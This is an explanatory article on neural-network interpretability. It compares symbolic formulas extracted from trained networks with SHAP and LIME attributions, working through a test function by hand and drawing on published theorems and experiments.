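# Symbolic formulas extracted from neural networks as explanations, compared with SHAP and LIME

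## What it means to explain a network with a formula

Researchers can sometimes rewrite a trained neural network as a short mathematical formula, or approximate it with one, so that a person can read how the inputs combine to give the output. SHAP and LIME, which are better known, leave the network unchanged and examine its predictions from outside. SHAP assigns each input a share of a prediction, and LIME fits a small linear model around a single prediction. All of these methods belong to interpretable machine learning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field back to the regression models of Gauss and Legendre. The field began to grow quickly around 2015, a few years after deep networks became popular.

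A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. An ordinary network works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation) to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the right answers in a data set. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed and every prediction is plain arithmetic, but there is so much of it that the network is hard to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions that their owners keep secret and for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and deep networks tend to be the second kind.

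### Formulas, complexity and fidelity

A closed-form formula is a finite expression built from inputs, constants, arithmetic and a fixed set of named functions such as sin, exp and log. Whether a relationship has a closed form depends on that set. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) mentions an equation for friction in pipes whose exact solution needs a function called Lambert W. If the set doesn't include Lambert W, a search program could return only logarithmic approximations.

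Any formula can be written as an expression tree, with inputs and constants at the tips of the branches and operations at the other nodes. The tree for y = 2·sin(x1)·x2 + 1 has eight nodes: two multiplications, an addition, a sine, two inputs and two constants. A formula's complexity is its size, usually measured by counting these nodes. PySR, the search program used by the software described in *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), measures it this way. Other papers count differently, so complexity figures from different papers may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues report operations and constants separately, while *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) counts the coefficients and linear terms that remain after pruning.

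Accuracy measures how close a model's outputs come to the data. Fidelity measures how close an explanation's outputs come to the model's, so a perfectly faithful formula copies the network's mistakes. A less faithful formula can be more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single path of the Lorenz system, a classic set of chaotic equations, and then fitted formulas to the core of the network. The original network predicted best on the training path, but the version with formulas in its core had a substantially lower average error over 200 other paths. That difference helps someone who wants to predict the Lorenz system, but it is an error in the explanation for someone who wants to know what the network had computed.

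Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole data set, and a local one covers a single prediction and its surroundings. Formulas can be either. SymTorch includes a method called SLIME, which works much like LIME but fits a small formula near the chosen point instead of a linear model. The formula may be badly wrong further from that point. Lipton (2016) similarly warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output, may look very different if one pixel is moved.

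Lipton also distinguishes transparent models, whose workings a person can follow, from post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that stays opaque. Post-hoc explanation preserves all of the model's predictive performance, but the explanation is separate from the model.

### Every trained network is already a formula

This contrast between opaque networks and readable formulas is less clean than it sounds, because a trained network already is a formula. The easiest case to see is a network with the ReLU activation (short for rectified linear unit), r(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a tiny example with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and no biases. The first layer computes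 r(x1), r(x2) and r(−x2). The second layer forms weighted sums of these and applies r again, and the output adds and subtracts the results. Substituting each layer into the next gives

N = r(r(x2) − r(−x2) − r(x1)) − r(r(x2)) + r(r(−x2)).

If r counts as a named function, this is a closed-form formula with 19 nodes. It is also much longer than it needs to be. The difference r(x2) − r(−x2) always equals x2, and applying r twice does the same as applying it once, so the network is exactly

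N = r(x2 − r(x1)) − x2,

which has seven nodes. Going through the cases makes it plainer still. The output is 0 when x1 is negative and x2 positive, it is −x1 when x1 is positive and x2 is larger than x1, and it is −x2 everywhere else.

Every ReLU network breaks into linear pieces like this. At a given input, each unit is either on, and passes its sum along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, r only multiplies by one or by zero, and a chain of weighted sums is itself a single weighted sum. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, give the general expression. For a network with two hidden layers it reads

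output = W·x + b, where W = w3·Γ2·w2·Γ1·w1.

Here w1, w2 and w3 are the weight matrices of the layers. Each Γ is a diagonal matrix with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off, and b gathers up the biases in the same manner. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a block of input space with flat sides. Within such a linear region the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. (Authors disagree on what to count as a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, and their tiny network has anywhere from three to seven regions depending on the choice.)

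In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned this fact into OpenBox, a method for explaining classifiers. OpenBox records the linear function for each region and the inequalities that bound the region. The complete list is mathematically equal to the network, so every ReLU network has a global explanation with perfect fidelity that can be obtained without a search.

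Such a formula can be enormous. One network that Chu and colleagues examined had two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allows up to 2^22, or about 4.2 million, patterns of on and off units, each with its own linear function. The 20,000 training points fell into only 266 of these patterns, but even 266 linear functions are a lot to read, and larger networks can have many more. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted the linear regions exactly for networks with three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden layers of 32 units. There were about 12,657 regions before training and between 6,163 and 12,209 after 100 passes through the training data, depending on the number of training examples. Those networks were learning random labels, and a smoother task might well leave a different number.

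Each region needs three weights and a constant for each output, so the list contains roughly 25,000 to 49,000 numbers, not counting the region boundaries. A network of that shape with one output has only 2,273 weights and biases, so the exact explanation is more than ten times as long as the network's own list of parameters. The length of the explanation is also hard to determine in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

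### Why the formula has to be short

Even the least readable network has a closed form, so closed form can't be what makes a formula an explanation. Lipton offers a better test, simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. The type of model does little to determine whether it passes. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a deep decision tree can fail, while a compact neural network may pass, as the seven-node network above easily does.

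Lipton adds that size can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of calculation behind one prediction. A decision tree may have many nodes but only a short path from top to bottom. Similarly, a list of linear regions may be long, but a person needs only one of the linear functions to reproduce a prediction. With three inputs, that takes about a minute, but with the 784 pixels of the clothing images that Chu and colleagues also used, even one function is too much for a person to work through.

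Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits given data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that this method aims directly at simulatability, because it looks for expressions short enough to inspect. Researchers can also test simulatability with people. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked respondents to pick a formula's output from several choices.

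An example from Gao and colleagues shows how much length matters. They trained a network on a million samples with 50 inputs, and wrote it out as a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants. A later simplification step reduced this to

y = 0.796·exp(z2)·sin(z1),

where z1 and z2 are weighted sums of a handful of the inputs, plus a constant in z1. Both versions are closed-form and both fit the data closely. A reader with a pocket calculator can work through the short one and can see that the output oscillates along one direction and grows exponentially along another. Nobody is going to see that in 519 constants.

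### Three relations between formula and model

Extracting a short formula usually involves approximation at some step, so the formula could relate to the network's predictions in one of three ways.

(a) The network may be a formula throughout training. Gao and colleagues build MorphingNet out of units that are each a closed-form function with adjustable parameters, so a user can write out the whole network exactly at any step. They check this by evaluating each exported formula and comparing its output with the network's. The full formula, with 519 constants, is the model itself. A simplification step then shortens it, keeping a change only if the error on held-out data stays within 10 percent of the original formula's error or below a small preset tolerance. The short formula is therefore a very close replacement for the trained network, and it becomes the model once someone uses it to predict.

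(b) A user may replace the network with a formula that approximates it. The main example is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve on each connection. After training, the user swaps each curve for a named function that resembles it, such as a sine. Sometimes no available function fits well. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that accurate predictions do not guarantee that the learned curves are close to any simple function. On eight noise-free test problems, Gao and colleagues found that replacing the curves with the exported formula roughly tripled a KAN's median error. If the user accepts that loss and predicts with the formula from then on, the formula is the model, and its accuracy matters far more than its fidelity to the discarded network.

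(c) The formula may accompany a network that still makes the predictions. It is then a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate another one. Like LIME's linear model, it only approximates the network, even though a formula can look exact. There is often a good reason to keep the network: in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, the original networks generally had the lowest prediction errors, while the formulas were more compact but matched the networks with varying fidelity.

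Rudin thinks this arrangement is a mistake for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of it. She assumes that a perfectly faithful explanation would also be readable, but OpenBox's list of regions shows that it need not be. Her objection still seems to apply to a short formula that explains a large network, because the formula must be wrong somewhere unless the network computes something simple.

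A formula can also match a network's outputs without matching its calculation. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. A surrogate based on race could imitate the predictions fairly well and lead a judge to wrongly believe that the model uses race. A formula in case (c) can mislead in the same way, but a formula in case (a), or in case (b) after the replacement, cannot, because its inputs are the ones that produce the prediction.

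A reader cannot tell from a formula alone whether it approximates part of a network or has replaced that part. In SymTorch, a user records the inputs and outputs of some part of a network, fits formulas to them and chooses one. One command replaces that part with the formula, and another restores the original. The formula itself doesn't change, but after the replacement it is exactly what that part of the network computes, rather than an approximation. The rest of the network remains as opaque as before.

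The function f = x1·x2 + x3², with three independent inputs, each uniform from −1 to 1, is a convenient test case for all of these methods. It can be worked through by hand, so anyone can check a formula or a set of scores against the right answer.

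## How SHAP and LIME work, and what they approximate

SHAP and LIME both give each input feature a score for a single prediction. They only need to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs, so they work on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a formula.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), based on the idea that a model too complicated to explain as a whole may still be close to linear around a single input x. The procedure has four steps.

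1. Make many altered copies of x. For a text, each copy lacks some of the words. For an image, some patches turn grey. For a table of numbers, the values move at random.
2. Run the model f on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x, namely π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ determines how far "local" reaches.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with at most K non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

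In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is a simplified description of the copy z, such as a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any linear model with more than K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K inputs exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The objective doesn't require g to be linear, and SLIME uses a small formula instead.

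Even a rough local fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

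Ribeiro and colleagues also state two limits of LIME. First, the simplified description may leave out what matters. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, a list of which image patches are present or absent cannot explain why. Second, the model may be strongly curved even close to x, so no linear model fits it well there. LIME can at least measure and report how well its linear model fits the samples.

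For numerical tables, LIME usually sorts each number into a bin first. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an input with the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7". If the input's value is 4, the linear model has a yes-or-no variable for whether it stays between 2 and 7, and that variable's coefficient compares staying in the bin with leaving it. If the user turns binning off, the coefficients are ordinary slopes.

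### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP uses a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

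Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are available. Add the inputs one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes when input i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. With M inputs it is

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

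Lundberg and Lee give three properties that an explanation of this additive kind should have:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the average output add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the example gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

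"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions plus a baseline add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature contributes zero (missingness), and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes to rely on it more (consistency). LIME with its usual settings does not have all three, and its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

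The theorem settles how to divide v among the inputs, but it leaves v itself open. A network with three inputs cannot run on two, so someone has to decide what goes in the empty place. There are two common definitions:

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]. Keep the inputs in S and fill the other places with values from the data, whatever the inputs in S are.
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. Average the output over cases that share the values in S.

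Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then suggest assuming independent inputs to make it computable, which turns it into the interventional version. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that the interventional version is more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out.

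To see the difference, add a fourth input, x4, to the test function f = x1·x2 + x3². The formula ignores x4, but x4 always equals x3 in the data. When both are 0, interventional Shapley values give x3 a score of −1/3 and x4 a score of zero. Conditional Shapley values give each of them −1/6, because x4 reveals x3 just as well as x3 itself does. This split is reasonable for finding which inputs carry information, but wrong for finding which inputs the model uses. Interventional values also have a drawback, since computing them means running the model on cases where x3 and x4 differ, which never occur in the data.

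The Shapley formula also needs v for every subset of the inputs. There are 8 subsets for three inputs and more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values by regression. It is LIME with particular settings. Each sample is a subset of the inputs, coded as ones and zeros, and the explanation is a linear function of that code with no complexity penalty. A subset with s of the M inputs present has the weight

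π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to match the average output and the prediction exactly. With 10 inputs, a subset of one or of nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. LIME, by contrast, gives high weight only to samples close to the original. If Kernel SHAP uses every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If it uses a random selection, they are estimates.

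### The scores for x1·x2 + x3²

The test function's output at the point (1, 1, 0) is 1. With each input independent and uniform from −1 to 1, its average output is 1/3, because x1·x2 averages zero and x3² averages 1/3. The Shapley values at that point must therefore add up to the difference, 2/3.

Learning that x3 is 0 lowers the expected output by 1/3, whichever other inputs are known, so the score of x3 is −1/3. Learning that x1 is 1 changes nothing while x2 is unknown, because x2 averages zero. If x2 is already known, learning x1 raises the expected output by 1. Since x2 comes before x1 in half of all orders, x1 gets a score of 1/2, and by symmetry so does x2. The scores add up to 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, which is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

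Now run LIME on the raw inputs, without bins, and perturb them with independent Gaussian noise e1, e2 and e3. The model's output becomes

f = (1 + e1)·(1 + e2) + e3² = 1 + e1 + e2 + e1·e2 + e3².

The noise and the distance weights are both symmetric, so e1·e2 and e3² are uncorrelated with each of the three perturbations and do not affect the slopes. With no penalty on the coefficients, the slopes are 1, 1 and 0, which equal the partial derivatives of f at that point.

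x3 has a negative Shapley value and a LIME slope of zero, and both are correct. Shapley values compare the point with an average input. Here x3 is 0, where x3² is smallest, so x3 pulls the prediction below the average. LIME's slopes describe small movements away from the point, and a small movement of x3 away from 0 hardly changes x3². The scores of x1 differ for a similar reason. Its LIME slope is 1 because x2 stays close to 1 in the samples, while its Shapley value is 1/2 because the product x1·x2 depends on both inputs and its contribution is split between them.

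At the point (−1, −1, 0), the output is again 1 and the Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and −1/3, but the slopes are now −1, −1 and 0. Increasing x1 because its Shapley value is positive would therefore lower the output.

### Three kinds of approximation

Both methods are often described as approximate, but this can refer to three separate losses.

**Sampling error** is the difference between the scores a program returns and those it would return with unlimited runs of the model. It can be large when many inputs interact. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) tested this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several inputs jointly and on none alone. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it well, and small samples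 produced spurious effects involving fewer inputs.

Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, but some kinds of model have shortcuts. For a linear model with independent inputs, the score of input i is its weight times (xi − E[xi]). TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees, and *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists it among several model-specific versions of SHAP. An exact algorithm removes the sampling error but not the other two losses.

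**The choice of baseline** is the decision about what to compare the input with. Here are five sets of scores for the test function at (1, 1, 0), all free of sampling error:

| Method and settings | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, missing inputs drawn from the data | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Shapley values, missing inputs set to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley values, missing inputs set to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
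| LIME, raw inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, three equal bins per input | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 | −4/9 |

Setting the missing inputs to 0 has some basis, since Lundberg and Lee suggest replacing missing inputs with their averages as a further shortcut. This is harmless for linear models, but here it removes the contribution of x3. The row for binned LIME is based on samples spread evenly within each bin. The scores of x1 and x2 then depend on σ, ranging from almost 0 with a very wide kernel to almost 2/3 with a very narrow one. Binned LIME gives x3 a negative score, as SHAP does, because it also compares the actual value with quite different ones.

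Taking more samples does not fix a badly chosen baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an example from text classification in which random samples replaced missing words. The method always ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but its ranks for "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases, even as the number of samples grew. Conditional sampling could also give misleading results for "plot" and "but".

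**Compression** is the loss from describing a function with one number per input. In the test case, the Shapley values imply that the expected output with only x1 available is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, but it is actually 1/3. Excluding the empty and full sets, the three inputs have six subsets, and the additive explanation is off by 1/2 for four of them. Kernel SHAP's regression cannot find a better fit, so more computation would not reduce this loss.

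Bordt and von Luxburg show that, for a given v, any function splits into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and interactions between two or more inputs. An input's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. A single score therefore cannot show whether an input acts alone or together with others, and an input can score zero because its interactions cancel out.

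The best defence of SHAP comes from the same analysis, which shows that interventional Shapley values recover the curve for each input if the model has no interactions, even when the inputs depend on one another. Bordt and von Luxburg ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on such a model, and the scores lay almost exactly on the true curve. In the test function, x3 does not interact with the other inputs, so a plot of its score at many points shows the parabola x3² − 1/3. But x1 interacts with x2 and its score is x1·x2/2, so a plot of that score against x1 shows only a cloud of points. Bordt and von Luxburg also define an extension that scores groups of inputs. With pairs allowed, x1 and x2 would each score 0 at (1, 1, 0) and the pair would score 1, which matches the structure of the formula.

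### Instability and disagreement

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the distance weights made the method fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Sokol and colleagues traced one of these sources to the bins. After LIME chooses a bin for a sample, it draws a random number from within that bin to give the model. They recommend drawing the numbers first and then sorting them into bins, which avoids this extra step. They also note that only a fixed random seed makes an explanation fully reproducible, though the sample it fixes can still be unrepresentative. More broadly, they argue in reply to critics that LIME is only one possible design, and that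 users should choose the sampling method, the simplified description and the simple model to suit the task.

Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into this. Almost all of them said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top inputs, their order or their signs differed.

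The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several models and four data sets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words at the same rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more on images, where both scored whole patches. They shared 95 percent of their top patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

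Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the explanations stabilised, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things, as the five rows of scores above do. This is a problem because users often don't know which of these things they need. When the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on, in 86 percent of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know.

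*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This changes the model rather than the explanations, and two methods that agree can still both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey argue instead that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the baseline and other choices along with the scores. That seems the better answer, because a score of −1/3 for x3 means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

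### Using scores to predict the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patient survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), who mention this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions may be no better than guesses.

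The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the score of an input depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with some input near x. In the worst case, any rule for deciding this has a true-positive rate no higher than its false-positive rate, which is no better than flipping a coin.

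The proof works because a Shapley value depends on the model's outputs for baseline data far from x. One can alter the model there until the score takes any desired value, without changing the model's behaviour near x. This requires some baseline data outside the neighbourhood of x and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. SHAP is reliable for linear models, which do not allow such changes.

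Bilodeau and colleagues show that the scores can also mislead for random curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, which are far too simple for the theorem to apply. If the average of xⁿ over the data lies between 1/2 and 1, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between a quarter and half of the time. This is one of their two answers to the objection that the theorem describes a worst case and that networks trained on real data may be less prone to the problem.

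They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, then used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, though not all, and no method did well on images.

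These results are strong evidence against reading a Shapley value as a slope. Even in the small test function, the score of x3 is zero when x3 is about 0.58, although the output is rising steeply there. Shapley values still describe how a prediction differs from the average, which is what the formula defines. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model many times. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of the cases where a 5 percent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent, with no false alarms.

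### Zero scores for inputs that matter

Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of an input over a whole data set and discard the input if the result is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this is unsafe, using a function of two inputs with all the data on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first input, but that input's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because the method fills in missing inputs independently and so runs the model on points off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to make the scores cancel. People can also deliberately build models that mislead SHAP and LIME.

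Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores fixes this problem, because the data then include the unrealistic combinations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score then justifies dropping the input. The guarantee holds for the scores Kernel SHAP produces, even if they approximate the true Shapley values badly.

A group around Joao Marques-Silva has argued since 2023 that even exact Shapley values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 is 0 and 3/2 when x2 is 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output and x2 makes no difference, yet the Shapley value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 1/4.

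The average output is 3/4. Learning x1 first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning x2 first raises it to 5/4, and learning x1 afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4 that cancels the gain from learning x1 first.

Such cases occur beyond a single toy model. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant input gets the largest score, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues add continuous examples. How often this happens in trained models is less clear, and *A Refutation* leaves identifying the affected functions to later work.

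In this line of work, an input is "relevant" if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. Shapley values instead measure changes in the average output, and learning x2 does raise that average for someone who does not yet know x1. The scores are therefore correct by their own definition, but a reader who takes a zero to mean "unimportant" will be badly wrong about x1.

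In both *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics object to v rather than to Shapley values as such. The proposed replacement sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise, so that an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a program that estimates these corrected scores, with the SHAP software on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They measured how far the rankings of the top inputs overlapped, from 0 for not at all to 1 for a perfect match, and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That conclusion does not hold for every data set, since the average overlap ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.84 on a table of iris flowers. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better, because it uses the critics' own definition of importance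 as the standard.

For a numerical output, the corrected scores also require someone to choose a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as the same prediction. At (1, 1, 0), fixing x1 and x2 keeps the test function's output within 1 of its original value, whatever x3 is. With a tolerance below 1, all three inputs are necessary and each scores 1/3. With a tolerance between 1 and 2, x1 and x2 are enough, and the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

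## Fitting a formula to a trained network

Symbolic distillation is the most general way to find a formula for a trained network. The user runs the network, or one part of it, on many inputs and then searches for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs. The formula can show interactions between inputs that SHAP and LIME scores do not show. Like SHAP and LIME, symbolic distillation works on any kind of network, but distilling an inner part requires access to the network's internal values.

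### The procedure

SymTorch, the package by Tan and colleagues, carries out the whole procedure:

1. Choose a target, which can be the whole network or any part that turns numbers into numbers.
2. Run the network on sample data and record the target's inputs and outputs.
3. Search for formulas that turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. A target with several outputs needs a formula for each.
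4. Keep the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, and drop any that a simpler formula matches or beats. The remaining list is the Pareto front.
5. Choose one formula from the front.
6. If desired, put the formula in the target's place and retrain the rest of the network around it.

The formula is only a surrogate until it becomes part of the model in step 6. After that, it stays fixed while the other layers adjust to its errors.

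Step 3 has to use the network's outputs. If it uses the original data instead, the formula may be a good model of the data, but it doesn't explain the network. This difference is easy to miss. In *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, Ravi Kumar and Sumitra (2026) train a network to smooth noisy data and then use the lasso to pick terms from a fixed list of functions and their pairwise products. With three inputs the list has 216 terms, including x1·x2 and x3², so the test function should be easy to find. But according to their equations, they fit the lasso to the original noisy data, not to the network's outputs.

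### How PySR searches

SymTorch uses PySR to search for formulas with an evolutionary algorithm. PySR keeps several separate populations of formulas, each stored as an expression tree, and runs many tournaments within each population. For each tournament, it draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines error and complexity. The fittest wins with a set probability. If it doesn't win, the next fittest gets the same chance, and so on. Weaker formulas therefore sometimes win, which helps keep the population varied.

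PySR then copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node of the tree. A crossover swaps branches with the next fittest formula. PySR accepts or rejects the result with a probability that depends on its fitness. After a set number of tournaments, it simplifies formulas, for example from x + x + x to 3·x, and adjusts their constants, because a formula with the right structure can fit the data very badly if its constants are wrong. PySR also occasionally moves formulas between populations.

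The user supplies the operator library. SymTorch's default library contains addition, multiplication, the reciprocal, the sine and the exponential. SymTorch counts each sine or exponential as three nodes. A random search may miss a formula even when the library allows it. Most of the searches that Tan and colleagues timed took 5 to 15 minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

### Choosing one formula

A front may hold a dozen formulas, and the most accurate one is usually the longest. PySR's selection score rewards a large fall in error for a small increase in length. For the formula in position j on the front,

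score = −log(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1)),

where the loss is the error against the recorded outputs.

Suppose a network has learned the test function f = x1·x2 + x3² with a mean squared error of 0.0001, and the library contains only addition and multiplication. A perfect search would find this front:

| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
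| 1 | 0.333 | 0.200 | none |
| 3 | x3·x3 | 0.111 | 0.29 |
| 5 | x1·x2 + 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.11 |
| 7 | x1·x2 + x3·x3 | 0.0001 | 3.4 |

The seven-node formula has the highest score by a wide margin. Longer formulas could match the network more closely by copying its small mistakes, but one that halved the remaining error with ten more nodes would score only 0.07. The score therefore tends to favour the function the network approximates over an exact copy of the network, with a small loss of fidelity.

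### Force laws inside a graph network

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) made the method widely known. Cranmer and three co-authors had already fitted formulas to part of a network in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), and the later paper generalized this approach.

Both papers use graph networks, which treat a physical system as a set of connected particles. One small network, the message function, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle. A second small network, the node function, takes that sum and the particle's own properties and outputs the particle's acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, since the sum of the forces on a body determines its acceleration.

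Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages should be related to the forces, even though training used only the accelerations. Their argument, leaving masses aside, assumes that the network is right for any number of particles. The node function must then turn one neighbour's message into the force that neighbour exerts, and the sum of two neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces, so it must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as a force, one can normally invert this linear map, and each message is then the true force up to a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

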